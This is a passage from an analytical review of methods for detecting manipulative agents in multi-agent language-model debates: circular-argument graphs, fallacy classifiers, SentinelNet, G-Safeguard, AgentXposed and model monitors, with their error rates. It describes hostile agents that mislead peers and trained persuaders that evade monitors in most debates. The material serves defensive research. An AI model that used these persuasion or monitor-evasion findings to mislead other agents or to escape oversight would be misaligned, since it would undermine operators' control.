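Standard algorithms do the fourth step exactly and almost instantly, so nearly all mistakes come from the other steps. In the last step, the outside claim must not depend on the cycle, and it should rest on something that others can check. Otherwise Agent A could escape detection by adding "experts agree".

Agent A writes that the drug works, that patients recover faster on it, that Agent A is 98% sure, and that the trial changes nothing. The program draws an arrow from "the drug works" to "patients recover faster" and another back. Nothing else in the message supports either claim, so the program flags the cycle.

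The result could change if the program searched the whole transcript for outside support. Agent B reported two means that weakly support the claim that patients recover faster. The program would count them as outside support for the cycle and would not flag Agent A, even though Agent A had dismissed that evidence. To avoid this, the program can check each participant's argument using only the support that participant cites.

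The word "because" complicates the third step, since it can introduce either a reason to believe something or a cause. A doctor who has watched patients recover might write that the drug works because they recovered faster, and that they recovered faster because the drug works. Her first "because" introduces evidence and her second introduces a cause, so she isn't arguing in a circle. Agent A is arguing in a circle, because it offers the drug's effect as its reason for believing that patients recover faster. A program that drew an arrow for every "because" would treat both messages alike. It should still clear the doctor in the last step if it recognises her observations as evidence.

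The program can merge too few claims or too many. If it treats "the drug is effective" and "the treatment does what it should" as different claims, it may miss a circular argument that uses one to support the other. If it merges "patients recovered faster in the trial" with "the drug speeds recovery", it will treat an ordinary argument from a trial result as circular.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, wrote a formal rule for begging the question in Prolog, a logic programming language. A claim X and an argument A match the rule if someone offers A in support of X, A explicitly means E, and E relies on X. In their example, the claim is that the Bible is true and the argument is that it is the word of God, which relies on what the Bible says about God. The rule has no condition about outside evidence, so unless "relies on" means "relies only on", it would also match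 the harmless pair of claims about inflammation and recovery. Xu and colleagues used the rule to generate examples of the fallacy, so they could choose cases that had no outside evidence, but a monitor can't choose the arguments it is given.

### Agents that cite each other

A circular argument can also span several messages, none of which is circular alone. For example, Agent A might write in the second round that it stands by its answer because Agent C agrees. In the third round, Agent C writes that it is more confident because Agent A has stood firm, and in the fourth, Agent A cites Agent C's growing confidence.

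Agreement is real evidence the first time. Suppose that two agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and that each is right 70% of the time. If they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

If Agent A later counts Agent C's continued agreement as a new, independent opinion, Agent A's confidence rises to 92.7%, although neither agent has received new information.

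A program can miss a circular argument if it treats the messages from each round as separate points. Each message can cite only earlier ones, so the citations never form a loop. To find the circle, the program has to merge an agent's early and late statements of the same answer. It should also record which answers the agents gave before reading one another, and count each of those once as support from outside the circle.

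Agent C's subgroup figure is a true fact from the trial report, and it comes from outside the circle. The program would therefore clear both agents, even though the figure is misleading without the other eleven subgroups. A support graph can show whether a circle has any evidence, but another check has to judge how good that evidence is.

### How accurately models draw the arrows

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) measured how well language models identify support between claims in student essays. Human annotators had already marked the claims, the reasons and the relations between them. The models received pairs of these claims and reasons from the same paragraph and had to decide whether one supported the other, attacked it or did neither. The 80 test essays contained 2,407 pairs.

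The study reports F1 scores. If P is precision and R is the detection rate,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.623 for support with a plain prompt and 0.636 when it reasoned step by step. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.635. Baba and Chudziak also had two agents debate each pair before a judge, which lowered the score to 0.609. When the agents debated only the 14% of pairs on which the first model was least certain, the score was 0.630. The highest score for attacks was 0.427, but the test contained only 42 attacks.

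If precision and detection rate were both 0.63, more than a third of the arrows on the graph would be wrong, and more than a third of the real ones would be missing. If the program found each real arrow with a probability of 0.63 and its errors were independent, it would find both arrows in Agent A's loop about 40% of the time, and all three arrows in a three-arrow loop about 25% of the time.

Agent A states its reasons openly, so a model would probably do better on its message than on the average essay. Debates are harder in other respects, because nobody has marked the claims in advance and a reason may appear in another agent's message from two rounds earlier. Merging paraphrases also introduces errors, since even people often disagree about whether an argument matches a key point. Models can also report links that don't exist, and a single false link can make a sound argument look circular.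 Baba and Chudziak tried to limit such errors by telling their judge to choose "no relation" when neither side had grounds for a link.

### Repetitive loops in reasoning models

The phrase "circular reasoning" also has a different meaning in research on language models. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a malfunction of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Such a model sometimes gets stuck repeating the same digits or sentences without reaching an answer.

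Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to provoke these loops, including long division, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They counted loops of digits and loops of statements separately.

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B before reasoning training | 20.6% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
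| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

No model looped on more than 10% of competition mathematics problems. Statement loops often followed a series of failed attempts in which the model kept starting sentences with "But" or "Wait". The model began to return to the same ideas before it repeated the same words. In two models, simple classifiers could tell looping from normal reasoning with more than 99% accuracy from the models' internal states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

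That accuracy doesn't carry over to circular arguments. A model that repeats the digits of a square root isn't arguing for anything. Agent A's argument is circular even though it states each claim once, and a hostile agent could spread the same argument over several varied, fluent paragraphs. An honest agent that keeps writing "the interval includes zero" repeats itself, but its evidence doesn't depend on its conclusion. The stage at which a model revisits the same ideas in new words looks more like a circular argument, but Duan and colleagues identified it by the similarity between sentences, which doesn't show whether one sentence supports another. An operator would also need access to the model's internal states, which a transcript doesn't contain.

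### How fallacy classifiers get their labels

Many researchers use a fallacy classifier instead of a graph. This is a model that reads a passage and picks the fallacy that fits best from a list. Some fine-tune a model for this, which means adjusting its parameters using labelled examples. Others give a general model the list and ask it to choose.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues published LOGIC, an influential dataset of fallacy examples, in 2022. Most examples are short statements from student quizzes, and each is labeled with one of 13 fallacies, including circular reasoning. Quiz questions usually illustrate one fallacy as clearly as possible, and Xu and colleagues consider many of them too easy. LOGIC has no label for a passage without a fallacy, so a classifier trained only on LOGIC would have to assign one of the 13 labels to Agent B's sound message, and researchers can't use the dataset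 to measure false alarms.

MAFALDA, which Chadi Helwe and colleagues published in 2024, covers 23 fallacies. Because readers often disagree about which fallacy a passage contains, a passage can have more than one correct answer. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) count 9,785 passages in MAFALDA but note that more than 90% have no labels.

In some newer datasets, a model is asked to write an argument containing a given fallacy, and that fallacy is used as the label, much as an assigned role is used to label hostile agents. This method produces many examples with little effort, but the model may write an argument that doesn't fit the label or is unusually easy to recognise.

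Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, tested a more elaborate prompt on LOGIC and four other datasets, which together cover 29 types of fallacy. A model first writes a counterargument, an explanation of the reasoning and a statement of the speaker's goal. It then turns each into a question about the passage. For their example "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks," one question is what the text reveals about the speaker's attitude to girls. The model classifies the passage using each question in turn. The final prompt contains all three questions, ranked by the model's confidence when using each.

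The following results are for GPT-4. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all labels, so rare fallacies count as much as common ones.

| Set | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, ranked questions | Macro-F1, plain prompt | Macro-F1, ranked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | 40% | 49% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Argotario (dialogues) | 60% | 84% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| News propaganda | 32% | 40% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
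| Covid-19 | 36% | 86% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Climate news | 18% | 78% | 0.11 | 0.71 |

Some of these gains are less certain than they look. The Covid-19 set has only 154 examples, and the reported accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 14, which would mean GPT-4 improved from five correct answers to twelve. On LOGIC, where a classifier must choose among 13 types of fallacy, GPT-4 was still wrong about half the time. Giving it definitions of the fallacies left its accuracy there at 40%. RoBERTa, a smaller model, reached 80% after fine-tuning with the explanation questions, probably in part because it had been trained on similar quiz examples.

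An average score across many fallacy types doesn't show how well a method detects circular arguments. A classifier could do well on emotional appeals, which often have distinctive vocabulary, but badly on circular arguments, which depend on how the claims relate to each other.

### How often classifiers find circular arguments

Xu and colleagues give separate figures for begging the question. They collected 502 posts from a Reddit forum for deliberately silly science questions, such as "Why do meteors always land in craters?" Two of the researchers independently labelled each post with one or more of 14 fallacies, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Three fallacies account for nearly 80% of the set, so the others have few examples.

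Xu and colleagues used their Prolog rules to generate more examples. Claude 3.7 supplied facts that fitted a rule, such as a claim and an argument that relies on it. The Prolog program checked the combination, and a model turned it into a sentence. They produced 20 sentences for each of 11 fallacies. GPT-4o then rated how well sentences fitted their label. The generated sentences for begging the question scored 2.97 out of 3, compared with 2.10 for sentences that Claude had written directly from a definition and examples. Human annotators who labelled the generated sentences agreed with a kappa of 0.77, but this figure doesn't cover the Reddit posts.

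Nine models then labeled the fallacies in both sets. The table shows how often a model included "begging the question" among its answers when that label was correct.

| Model | Reddit posts | Generated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 | 71% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 | 57% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 57% | 75% |
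| o3-mini | 43% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 43% | 100% |
| Grok-2 | 43% | 100% |

On average, the models found 60% of the circular Reddit posts and 96% of the generated sentences. The Reddit percentages are all multiples of one seventh, so the set probably contains only seven circular posts. The best and worst models would then differ by three posts, too few to rank them. The results for generated sentences are more precise but probably too optimistic, since every sentence came from the same short rule.

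The figures are detection rates, so wrong labels do not lower them. A model that listed many fallacies for every post would have scored well, and the Claude 3.7 models gave many more labels than the others.

To measure false alarms, Xu and colleagues added 502 sound sentences from ordinary web pages. All nine models missed very few fallacies but wrongly flagged many of the sound sentences. Claude 3.7 flagged "If you are a beginner, it is best to begin with a flat board" as too general. Models that reason at length before answering tended to raise more false alarms, although they were generally better at naming the type of fallacy. The task may have contributed to these false alarms by implying that there was a fault to find.

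A high F1 can hide a high false positive rate when half of the examples are fallacies. Suppose a classifier flags all 502 fallacies and half of the 502 sound sentences. Its precision is 67% and its F1 is 0.80. If only 5% of the messages in a debate contained a fallacy, its precision would fall below 10%.

Detection may also be harder in debates than in this test. A joke about meteors differs in style from a sentence on an ordinary web page, so a model could tell many examples apart without following their logic. Honest and manipulative messages in a debate have the same subject and often the same style. Each example in the test was also a single sentence or short post, whereas a circular argument in a debate can span several messages.

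### Resisting a fallacy without spotting it

Spotting circular arguments, which a monitor has to do, is a different ability from resisting them, which a judge or peer has to do. A model can resist a circular argument simply because it could already answer the question correctly, and it can recognise a fallacy when asked about it but still be persuaded by it in conversation.

*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether language models resist fallacious arguments. A copy of GPT-3.5 tried to persuade a debater model of 200 claims on controversial topics, such as whether declawing a cat should be illegal. In one condition it argued normally, and in another a separate model rewrote its arguments to include fallacies. As the debater, GPT-3.5 accepted 29% of the claims after normal arguments and 37% after fallacious ones. GPT-4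 accepted 37% and 67%.

Payandeh and colleagues summarise this as GPT-3.5 being convinced 41% more often by fallacies and GPT-4 69% more often, but the rates imply increases of 28% and 81%. The topics had no correct answers, so changing position wasn't necessarily a mistake. The instructions for the fallacious arguments listed false information among the fallacies, so some of the persuasion may have come from invented facts. The instructions didn't name circular reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about it.

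LoFa, a test by Shen and colleagues, contains 1,952 questions with known answers and nearly 19,500 arguments for wrong answers, with ten types of fallacy. One program collected real facts from Wikipedia, the model DeepSeek-R1 invented false ones, and other models combined the two into arguments, each with an assigned fallacy. A labelling model then checked each argument and sent it back for rewriting until the model recognised the intended fallacy. This model agreed with a panel of five people more than 95% of the time.

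The test first asks a model the question and continues only if the model answers correctly. It then states the false answer without an argument and drops any case in which the model accepts it. In the remaining cases, the model reads up to three fallacious arguments and answers the question again after each one. The resistance score is

LFR@3 = (cases not turned to a wrong answer after three arguments) / (cases that passed both earlier steps)

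Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but accepts the false claim in ten of those 80 when it is stated without an argument. If the model avoids a wrong answer in 56 of the remaining 70 after all three arguments, its score is 80%. Answering "don't know" counts as resistance.

| Model | Circular reasoning | Appeal to authority | Equivocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 59% | 26% |
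| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 72% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 80% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 67% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 80% | 87% |

These are averages over four sets of questions. The published averages for GPT-4 repeat its results on one set for eight of the ten fallacies, so the table uses the mean of its four separate results instead.

All five models resisted circular reasoning better than appeals to authority or equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning during the argument. In one equivocation, the persuader claimed that Brazil had "hosted" the 2022 World Cup in spirit, and a Llama model eventually accepted this. Circular arguments may therefore do less damage than some other fallacies, at least to a model that already knows the answer. The test excludes questions that the model got wrong at the start, although judges need good arguments most when they don't know the answer.

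The circular arguments were also rather clumsy. One, which claims that silicon is the most abundant element in the earth's crust, ends with "Circular? Yes—but that's what makes it irrefutable." The checking process probably encouraged this, because an argument is more likely to pass if its fallacy is stated outright. A subtler circular argument might persuade more models and would also be harder for a monitor to spot.

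LoFa can't show how much of the persuasion came from the fallacies, because the arguments also contained invented facts and the model had to answer repeatedly under pressure. To separate these influences, researchers would need one version in which the persuader only repeats the false claim three times, and another that uses the same invented facts without a fallacy.

### Circular reasoning in simulated discussions

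In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) looked for fallacies in discussions with no hostile agent. They simulated populations of 140 agents that ran on one of two small models, Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B. The agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after all its parts have been replaced. Each agent had an opinion on a seven-point scale. In each encounter, one agent tried to persuade another. The second agent explained its reaction and could move one point towards or away from the persuader's opinion.

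Cau and colleagues report that circular reasoning was frequent in the replies of Llama agents discussing the statement that the ship remains the same. It was less common in replies from Mistral agents in one of the other settings. The persuaders relied mainly on irrelevant points, appeals to credibility and appeals to emotion. If the labels are right, honest agents often use circular reasoning, and a monitor that treated it as a sign of hostility would wrongly flag many of them.

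The choice of topic may explain part of this result. In the drug trial debate, agents can cite means, an interval and a number of patients, but no measurement can settle whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship. An agent justifying its opinion about the ship can easily end up writing that it is the same because its identity has not changed.

Counts of the different fallacies can't show whether the labels are correct. The category names, such as "fallacy of relevance" and "fallacy of credibility", are the same as those in LOGIC, and a classifier trained only on LOGIC would have to assign a fallacy to every message. Before relying on the reported frequency of circular reasoning, an operator would want several people to label a sample of the replies, with "no fallacy" as an option. The operator could then check whether people agree on what counts as circular reasoning in this kind of discussion,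 and whether the automatic labels match theirs closely enough for the reported frequency to be roughly right.

The study offers no evidence that circular arguments persuaded any agents. In the balanced populations, Llama agents changed their opinion after a fallacious message in 72% to 75% of cases, but those messages came from the persuaders, who seldom used circular arguments. Llama agents also tended to accept almost any opinion they heard, so they might have changed their opinion just as often after a sound argument.

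## Detectors that judge a participant over a whole debate

Checks for circular arguments, unsupported confidence and dismissed evidence judge individual messages. But an operator usually has to decide whether the group should keep listening to a particular agent, so some researchers have built detectors that judge a participant over several rounds. Most of these detectors either learn from examples how hostile participants write or use a model to identify the hostile agent from the transcript, rather than looking for specific faults.

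Weak evidence can add up over a whole debate. Suppose a check flags 60% of hostile agents' messages and 20% of honest agents' messages, and one agent in ten is hostile. After one flag, the chance that an agent is hostile is 25%. If the check flags the same agent in three rounds in a row and its errors are independent, the chance is 75%. But the errors usually aren't independent. A check that flags Agent D for writing "No. Read the trial." will probably flag its other equally short messages too, so three such flags are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

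### How SentinelNet learns to score replies

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, trained a detector for debates among peers. Each protected agent runs its own copy and decides which peers to ignore, so the group doesn't depend on a central monitor that could fail.

Records of real attacks are scarce, so Feng and Pan staged attacks themselves. Groups of five agents, one or two of them hostile, debated for three to six rounds. Depending on the debate, the hostile agents used misleading rhetoric, as in Amayuelas and colleagues' experiment, exploited the pattern of who could message whom, or tampered with messages between agents. The questions covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The debates yielded more than 100,000 training pairs.

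Each training example contains the question, a summary of the debate so far, a good reply, a bad reply and a reference answer. In one example, the agents read a passage about lightning and must pick the false statement out of four. The correct choice is the statement that swimming during a thunderstorm is a good idea. The bad reply accepts that this statement is false, which should be enough to answer the question. But it picks the statement that lightning kills about one person a day in the United States, arguing that an average doesn't mean exactly one death every day. A check for dismissed evidence might also have caught this reply.

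The scorer is a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Feng and Pan fine-tuned to give each reply a single number, R. Training minimises the loss

L = −E[log σ(R(good) − R(bad))] − α E[log σ(R(good) − R(reference))]

Here E is the average over the training examples, α sets the weight of the second term, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a difference between scores into a number between 0 and 1. If a good reply scores 2 and a bad one scores 0, the first term is 0.13. If they score the same, it is 0.69, and if the scores are swapped, it is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the scores of good replies above those of bad ones. Only the differences between replies to the same question count, so a score of 1.5 in one debate needn't mean the same as 1.5 in another. A ranking within each debate is therefore safer than a fixed cut-off.

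Feng and Pan intend the second term to keep good replies in line with the facts. But as written, the term is smallest when a good reply scores far above the reference answer, not when the two scores match. If a good reply scores 2 and the reference answer scores 4, the loss on this term is 2.13, even if neither contains a mistake. The term therefore pushes down the scores of the reference answers, and it is hard to see how that teaches the scorer accuracy. The scorer probably learns mostly from the first term.

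### Isolating the lowest-scored agents

During a debate, a protected agent scores every reply in the round and puts the k lowest-scored agents on a blacklist. It discards their messages, summarises the rest, and writes its own reply from the summary. In the next round it scores all the agents again and adds the k lowest to the same list, and it never removes an agent. Each protected agent keeps its own list, so others can still read the messages of an agent it has blacklisted, although copies of one scorer will often rank the agents the same way.

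Suppose that k is 1 and that the scorer gives these invented scores in the drug-trial debate: 0.2 to Agent A, 0.4 to Agent D, 0.6 to Agent C and 0.9 to Agent B. The others stop listening to Agent A, and if they count only the remaining votes, the right answer wins by two to one. In the next round, Agent A writes a fuller message, and Agent D, whose message is still short, gets the lowest score. Agent D joins Agent A on the list, which leaves Agents B and C with one vote each for different answers.

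Agent C never came last, because its one fact is true and it writes well. If Agent C is hostile and Agent A is honestly mistaken, as assumed earlier, then both isolated agents were honest, although isolating Agent A improved the vote.

### Between 86% and 92%, or close to 100%

Feng and Pan tested the scorer in groups of five honest agents and three hostile ones. They used six sets of questions and six kinds of attack, three of which were not in the scorer's training data. The share of agents it classified correctly ranged from 85.9% on common-sense questions to 92.1% on medical ones. It wrongly flagged 8–13% of honest agents and missed 9–14% of hostile ones.

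According to the abstract, however, detection is "close to 100% within two debate rounds". This larger figure may count a hostile agent as caught if it is blacklisted in either round. If the scorer misses 12% of hostile agents in each round and its errors are independent, it would miss only 1.4% in both. But honest agents are also ranked twice, so a false positive rate of 10% per round would grow to 19% over two rounds. A detection figure of nearly 100% would then be correct but would leave out the increase in false positives. This explanation is a guess, since the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.

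With the defence, average accuracy under the rhetorical attack rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the third. Under AutoInject, which adapts its messages to the other agents' replies, it rose from 74% to 86%. Groups without hostile agents scored 97–98%, so the defence recovered most of the loss. Part of the recovery came from removing three wrong votes from the eight, which helps the majority even if no agent resists persuasion. The scoring added only about 5% to the running time.

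### What the scorer may have learned

Feng and Pan label their training debates by whether the final answer is correct. As the comparison of labels showed, a scorer trained this way can learn to spot wrong answers without learning to detect manipulation. The test would hardly reveal which of the two it had learned. Honest groups were right 97–98% of the time, so honest agents probably seldom defended a wrong answer for long, while hostile agents were assigned to defend one.

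A much simpler rule, isolating every agent whose first answer differs from the most common one, might have done equally well without reading any arguments. Before any persuasion starts, five honest agents who mostly know the answer will agree with one another, and three hostile agents will answer differently. Feng and Pan don't compare their scorer with such a rule, so their results don't show how much the scorer gains from reading the text.

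Qwen2.5-72B played the honest agents and the newer Qwen3-235B-A22B played the hostile ones. The two may differ in layout, length and phrasing, so the scorer could also have learned to recognise the newer model. The paper's threat model assumes that hostile agents have the same underlying model as the others. Repeating the test with the models swapped would show whether these differences in style affect the scores.

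Feng and Pan consider whether an attacker might imitate the style of good replies. They answer that the scorer relies on whether the content is correct, and that inconsistencies would show up over several rounds, but they offer no experiment to support this. If they are right, the scorer would also pass a misleading argument for a correct answer and reject an honest mistake. The scorer's size is another reason for doubt, because a three-billion-parameter model often can't correctly answer a question that much larger models are debating. It would then have to rely on something other than correctness.

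Feng and Pan also accept that real-world attacks may differ from the ones they simulated, but they expect the variety of their training data to help. The results for the three unfamiliar attacks give this some support. By the third round, accuracy was 83–88% under those attacks, compared with 90–94% under the familiar ones. Feng and Pan regard the unfamiliar attacks as stronger, so the gap may reflect the attacks' strength, their novelty or both.

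### What happens when every agent is honest

Isolating the k lowest-scored agents requires a good estimate of how many agents are hostile. Three of the eight agents in the test were hostile, and the paper doesn't give the value of k. If k was 3, it matched the number of hostile agents exactly, but the same setting would isolate at least three agents in a group of eight honest ones. Even with k at 1, the rule would isolate one of those eight in the first round.

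A perfect scorer wouldn't solve this. Suppose an operator runs ten debates with k set to 3, and three of the eight agents in one debate are hostile, with none in the other nine. The rule isolates at least 30 agents, of whom at most three are hostile, so its precision can't exceed 10%.

The version of the paper published at the ACM Web Conference in 2026 reports a false positive rate of 8–13% when all the agents are honest. Most of that range is below 12.5%, the lowest rate the published procedure can produce for a group of eight, so either the groups were larger or the test used a cut-off that isn't in the procedure. The paper also gives the same range, and cites the same chart, for debates with hostile agents, so the rate for honest groups may not be a separate measurement.

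Feng and Pan respond that an agent has to score low consistently over several rounds before its isolation becomes permanent. In their published procedure, however, a single low ranking puts an agent on the list, and it stays there. The rule in their response would probably be better. If errors were independent between rounds, as before, requiring an agent to fail both of two rounds would lower the false positive rate from 10% to 1% and the detection rate from 88% to 77%.

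Their better defence is that accuracy in all-honest debates stayed at 97–98%. Ignoring a few honest peers barely lowers accuracy when the remaining agents already know the answer. It could lower accuracy a lot when only one or two agents know it, since Pitre and colleagues found that groups overrule correct minorities even without a blacklist.

### Message patterns, memory and questionnaires

Other detectors rely less on the quality of each reply. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a group as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links, and looks for agents whose position in it is abnormal. The researchers attacked groups through the agents' instructions, tools and memories. They arranged the agents in chains, trees, stars and random networks, and report that the detector also worked in larger groups without further training. Unlike a support graph, this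 graph records only who talks to whom. It can help trace an error back to the agent that introduced it, but it can't show on its own whether that agent argued in a circle.

*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) focuses on protecting agents' messages and memory by organising their data in a hierarchy. The researchers tested it on simulated data in controlled settings and recommend field trials.

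Feng and Pan ran G-Safeguard and AgentSafe on their own debates. G-Safeguard classified 68–73% of agents correctly and AgentSafe 74–79%, both well below SentinelNet. The comparison favours SentinelNet because Feng and Pan designed it, chose the attacks, and had trained its scorer on three of the six. Their version of AgentSafe, as they describe it, puts safety guidelines in the agents' prompts and has the agents check one another's reasoning. The original manages data in a hierarchy, so the result may be weak evidence of how well it works.

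*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that hide their intentions while appearing to play their assigned role, and describes a detector called AgentXposed. The detector asks each agent increasingly probing questions, builds a personality profile from the answers, and compares the profile with how the agent behaves in the group. When it finds a suspect, the operator can send messages that try to steer the agent back to its task, or remove the agent.

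| Detector | Main signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelNet | Score of each reply compared with the others in its round | 85.9–92.1% of agents classified correctly |
| G-Safeguard | Pattern of messages between agents | 68–73% in SentinelNet's test |
| AgentSafe, as adapted for SentinelNet's test | Safety guidelines and checks between agents | 74–79% in SentinelNet's test |
| AgentXposed | Questionnaires, personality profiles and behaviour | High accuracy claimed for six types of hostile agent |

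Questioning agents can produce evidence that the debate itself doesn't contain. An operator could ask Agent C how many subgroups it looked at and easily expose a false answer by checking the trial report. But a hostile agent can answer a questionnaire as an honest agent would. The method also requires agents that will answer questions, so an operator can't apply it to a finished transcript.

Two further methods extend the graph approach. *GUARDIAN* (2025) follows the graph through time and trains a model to compress and then reconstruct it, without labels for hostile agents. It treats agents and messages that the model reconstructs badly as anomalies. This avoids the problem of choosing a label, but it may also flag the one agent that is right in a mistaken group, since that agent is unusual too. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2026)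 works backwards from the group's final decision through the messages to calculate how much each agent contributed to it. An operator who knows that the decision was wrong could use this to find its source. If the operator doesn't know, a large contribution could equally belong to the agent with the best argument.

### Asking a model to name the culprit

The simplest detector needs no training. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues gave finished debates to a model and asked it which agent, if any, was an adversary. This monitor was Qwen3.5-9B, the same model that played the honest agents, with its extended reasoning turned off. It read the question and three rounds of arguments and answers from four agents, but wasn't given the correct answer or told whether an attack had taken place. The researchers told it that all four agents might be honest, and that a mistake or a changed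 answer is not in itself evidence of manipulation. It replied with a single digit, from 1 to 4 for a suspect or 0 for none.

Ju and colleagues tested the detector on persuaders based on earlier work. Each persuader was the fourth participant in 1,200 debates, three on each of 400 difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Persuader | Honest agents' final accuracy | Debates in which the monitor named it |
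|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – |
| ToMAP, trained to anticipate its listener | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| Best of several drafts, after Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% | 27.1% |
| Best of several drafts, after Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4% | 30.0% |
| Trained on pairs of better and worse messages | 53.5% | 40.2% |
| P-RL, trained by trial and error | 42.8% | 58.7% |

In debates without an attack, the monitor still accused an agent 20.5% of the time. If it had accused agents at that rate in every debate and picked them at random, it would have named the persuader in about 5% of cases. The observed rates of 27–60% are far higher, so the monitor was using evidence in the text. A persuader that Ju and colleagues trained did more damage than any of the others, and the monitor named it in only 13.0% of debates.

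P-RL was one of the two persuaders that the monitor named most often, yet it did the most damage of the five. The agents it misled were copies of the monitor's own model, so the same model could often identify the persuader when asked to look for one but was misled by it when its task was to answer the question. It might therefore help to run the monitor after each round and tell the agents which participant it names, although the experiment didn't test this.

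The makeup of the group may have contributed to the false accusations. In the attacked debates, one of the three honest agents had instructions to be extremely suggestible and to prefer other agents' answers to its own. In one transcript, such an agent says it is "extremely suggestible" before answering. If the honest groups also contained such agents, their odd remarks and abrupt changes of mind could have drawn suspicion, and the monitor might accuse fewer agents in a group without them.

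The published results don't show whether the monitor, when it missed a persuader, labeled every agent honest or flagged an honest one instead. The second error is worse for an operator who removes flagged agents, because the group loses an honest vote and keeps the persuader.

The monitor also gives the operator nothing to check, because it outputs a digit without quoting the sentence that led to the score. SentinelNet's score has the same problem. A check for circular argument or dismissed evidence points to particular claims, which a person can compare with the transcript. An operator could use the monitor to pick out a suspect and then run those checks on the suspect's messages.

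### Filtering replies and training agents to resist

Ju and colleagues also tested four defences that change what the honest agents read or how they respond. Three of them are filters, which each honest agent applies to the previous round's replies before it writes its next one:

- W-MSR removes the reply of one dissenting peer, the one whose answer has the least support among the replies received.
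- CP-WBFT hides every peer whose token probability for its chosen answer is lower than the agent's own.
- SAC has a model score the replies for reliability, and removes the lowest-scored peer if it scores below the agent's own reply.

SAC resembles SentinelNet but avoids the problem with k, since it removes no peers when they all score at least as well as the agent itself.

The fourth defence changes the agents through fine-tuning. Ju and colleagues ran each question with and without a persuader and sampled several replies from an honest agent under attack. They then trained the model to prefer replies that matched the answer it had given at the same point in the debate without the persuader. The training never used the correct answers, so it taught agents to keep the answer they would have reached without the persuader, whether or not that answer was right.

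The table shows the honest agents' accuracy without an attack and against the persuader that Ju and colleagues trained themselves.

| Defence | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Training the agents | 71.3% | 68.8% |

W-MSR did best among the filters, although it only counts answers and does not assess the arguments. Counting suits a group with one hostile agent and three honest ones. It would work against an honest agent that was the only one to know the answer, and it would stop working once the persuader had convinced another agent. SAC does assess the arguments, but it recovered less. Its verifier seems to have rated many of the persuader's replies at least as reliable as the agent's own.

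The CP-WBFT filter helped least, even though the experiment gave it an advantage that it might not have in practice. The experimenters had fixed the persuader's answer in advance, and the persuader's own model usually gave that answer a low probability. The filter also needs token probabilities from every participant, including the hostile one. Stated confidence would not be a good substitute, for the same reason that it is a poor way to weight votes.

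Filters can do harm even when no agent is hostile. In a separate game, three honest agents tried to gather at the same position on a line. With no attack, they succeeded in 45.8% of games without a defence, but in only 25.1% with SAC. In the debates without an attack, any harm from SAC was too small to distinguish from chance.

Training the agents also helped against P-RL, a persuader they had not met in training. Their accuracy against it was 68.1%, compared with 42.8% for untrained agents. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, which suggests that any good corrections the agents rejected by holding on to their answers did little harm here. The method doesn't flag a hostile member in the group, and an operator can't use it on agents that belong to someone else. None of the persuaders had a chance to adapt to the defences, so a determined attacker might do better against all four.

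### Base rates

SentinelNet's figures come from groups in which 37.5% of agents were hostile. In an ordinary deployment the share is probably far lower. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and p the base rate, then

precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

A detection rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 10% are typical of Feng and Pan's results. At these rates, precision depends on the base rate as follows.

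| Share of agents that are hostile | Precision |
|---|---|
| 3 in 8 | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 49% |
| 1 in 20 | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |

The designers would have to cut the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.9%, without losing any detections, to raise precision to 50% when one agent in a hundred is hostile. This calculation also assumes that the detector can flag no one when every agent looks honest. A detector that always flags k agents can't do that, so its precision would be even lower in groups of eight.

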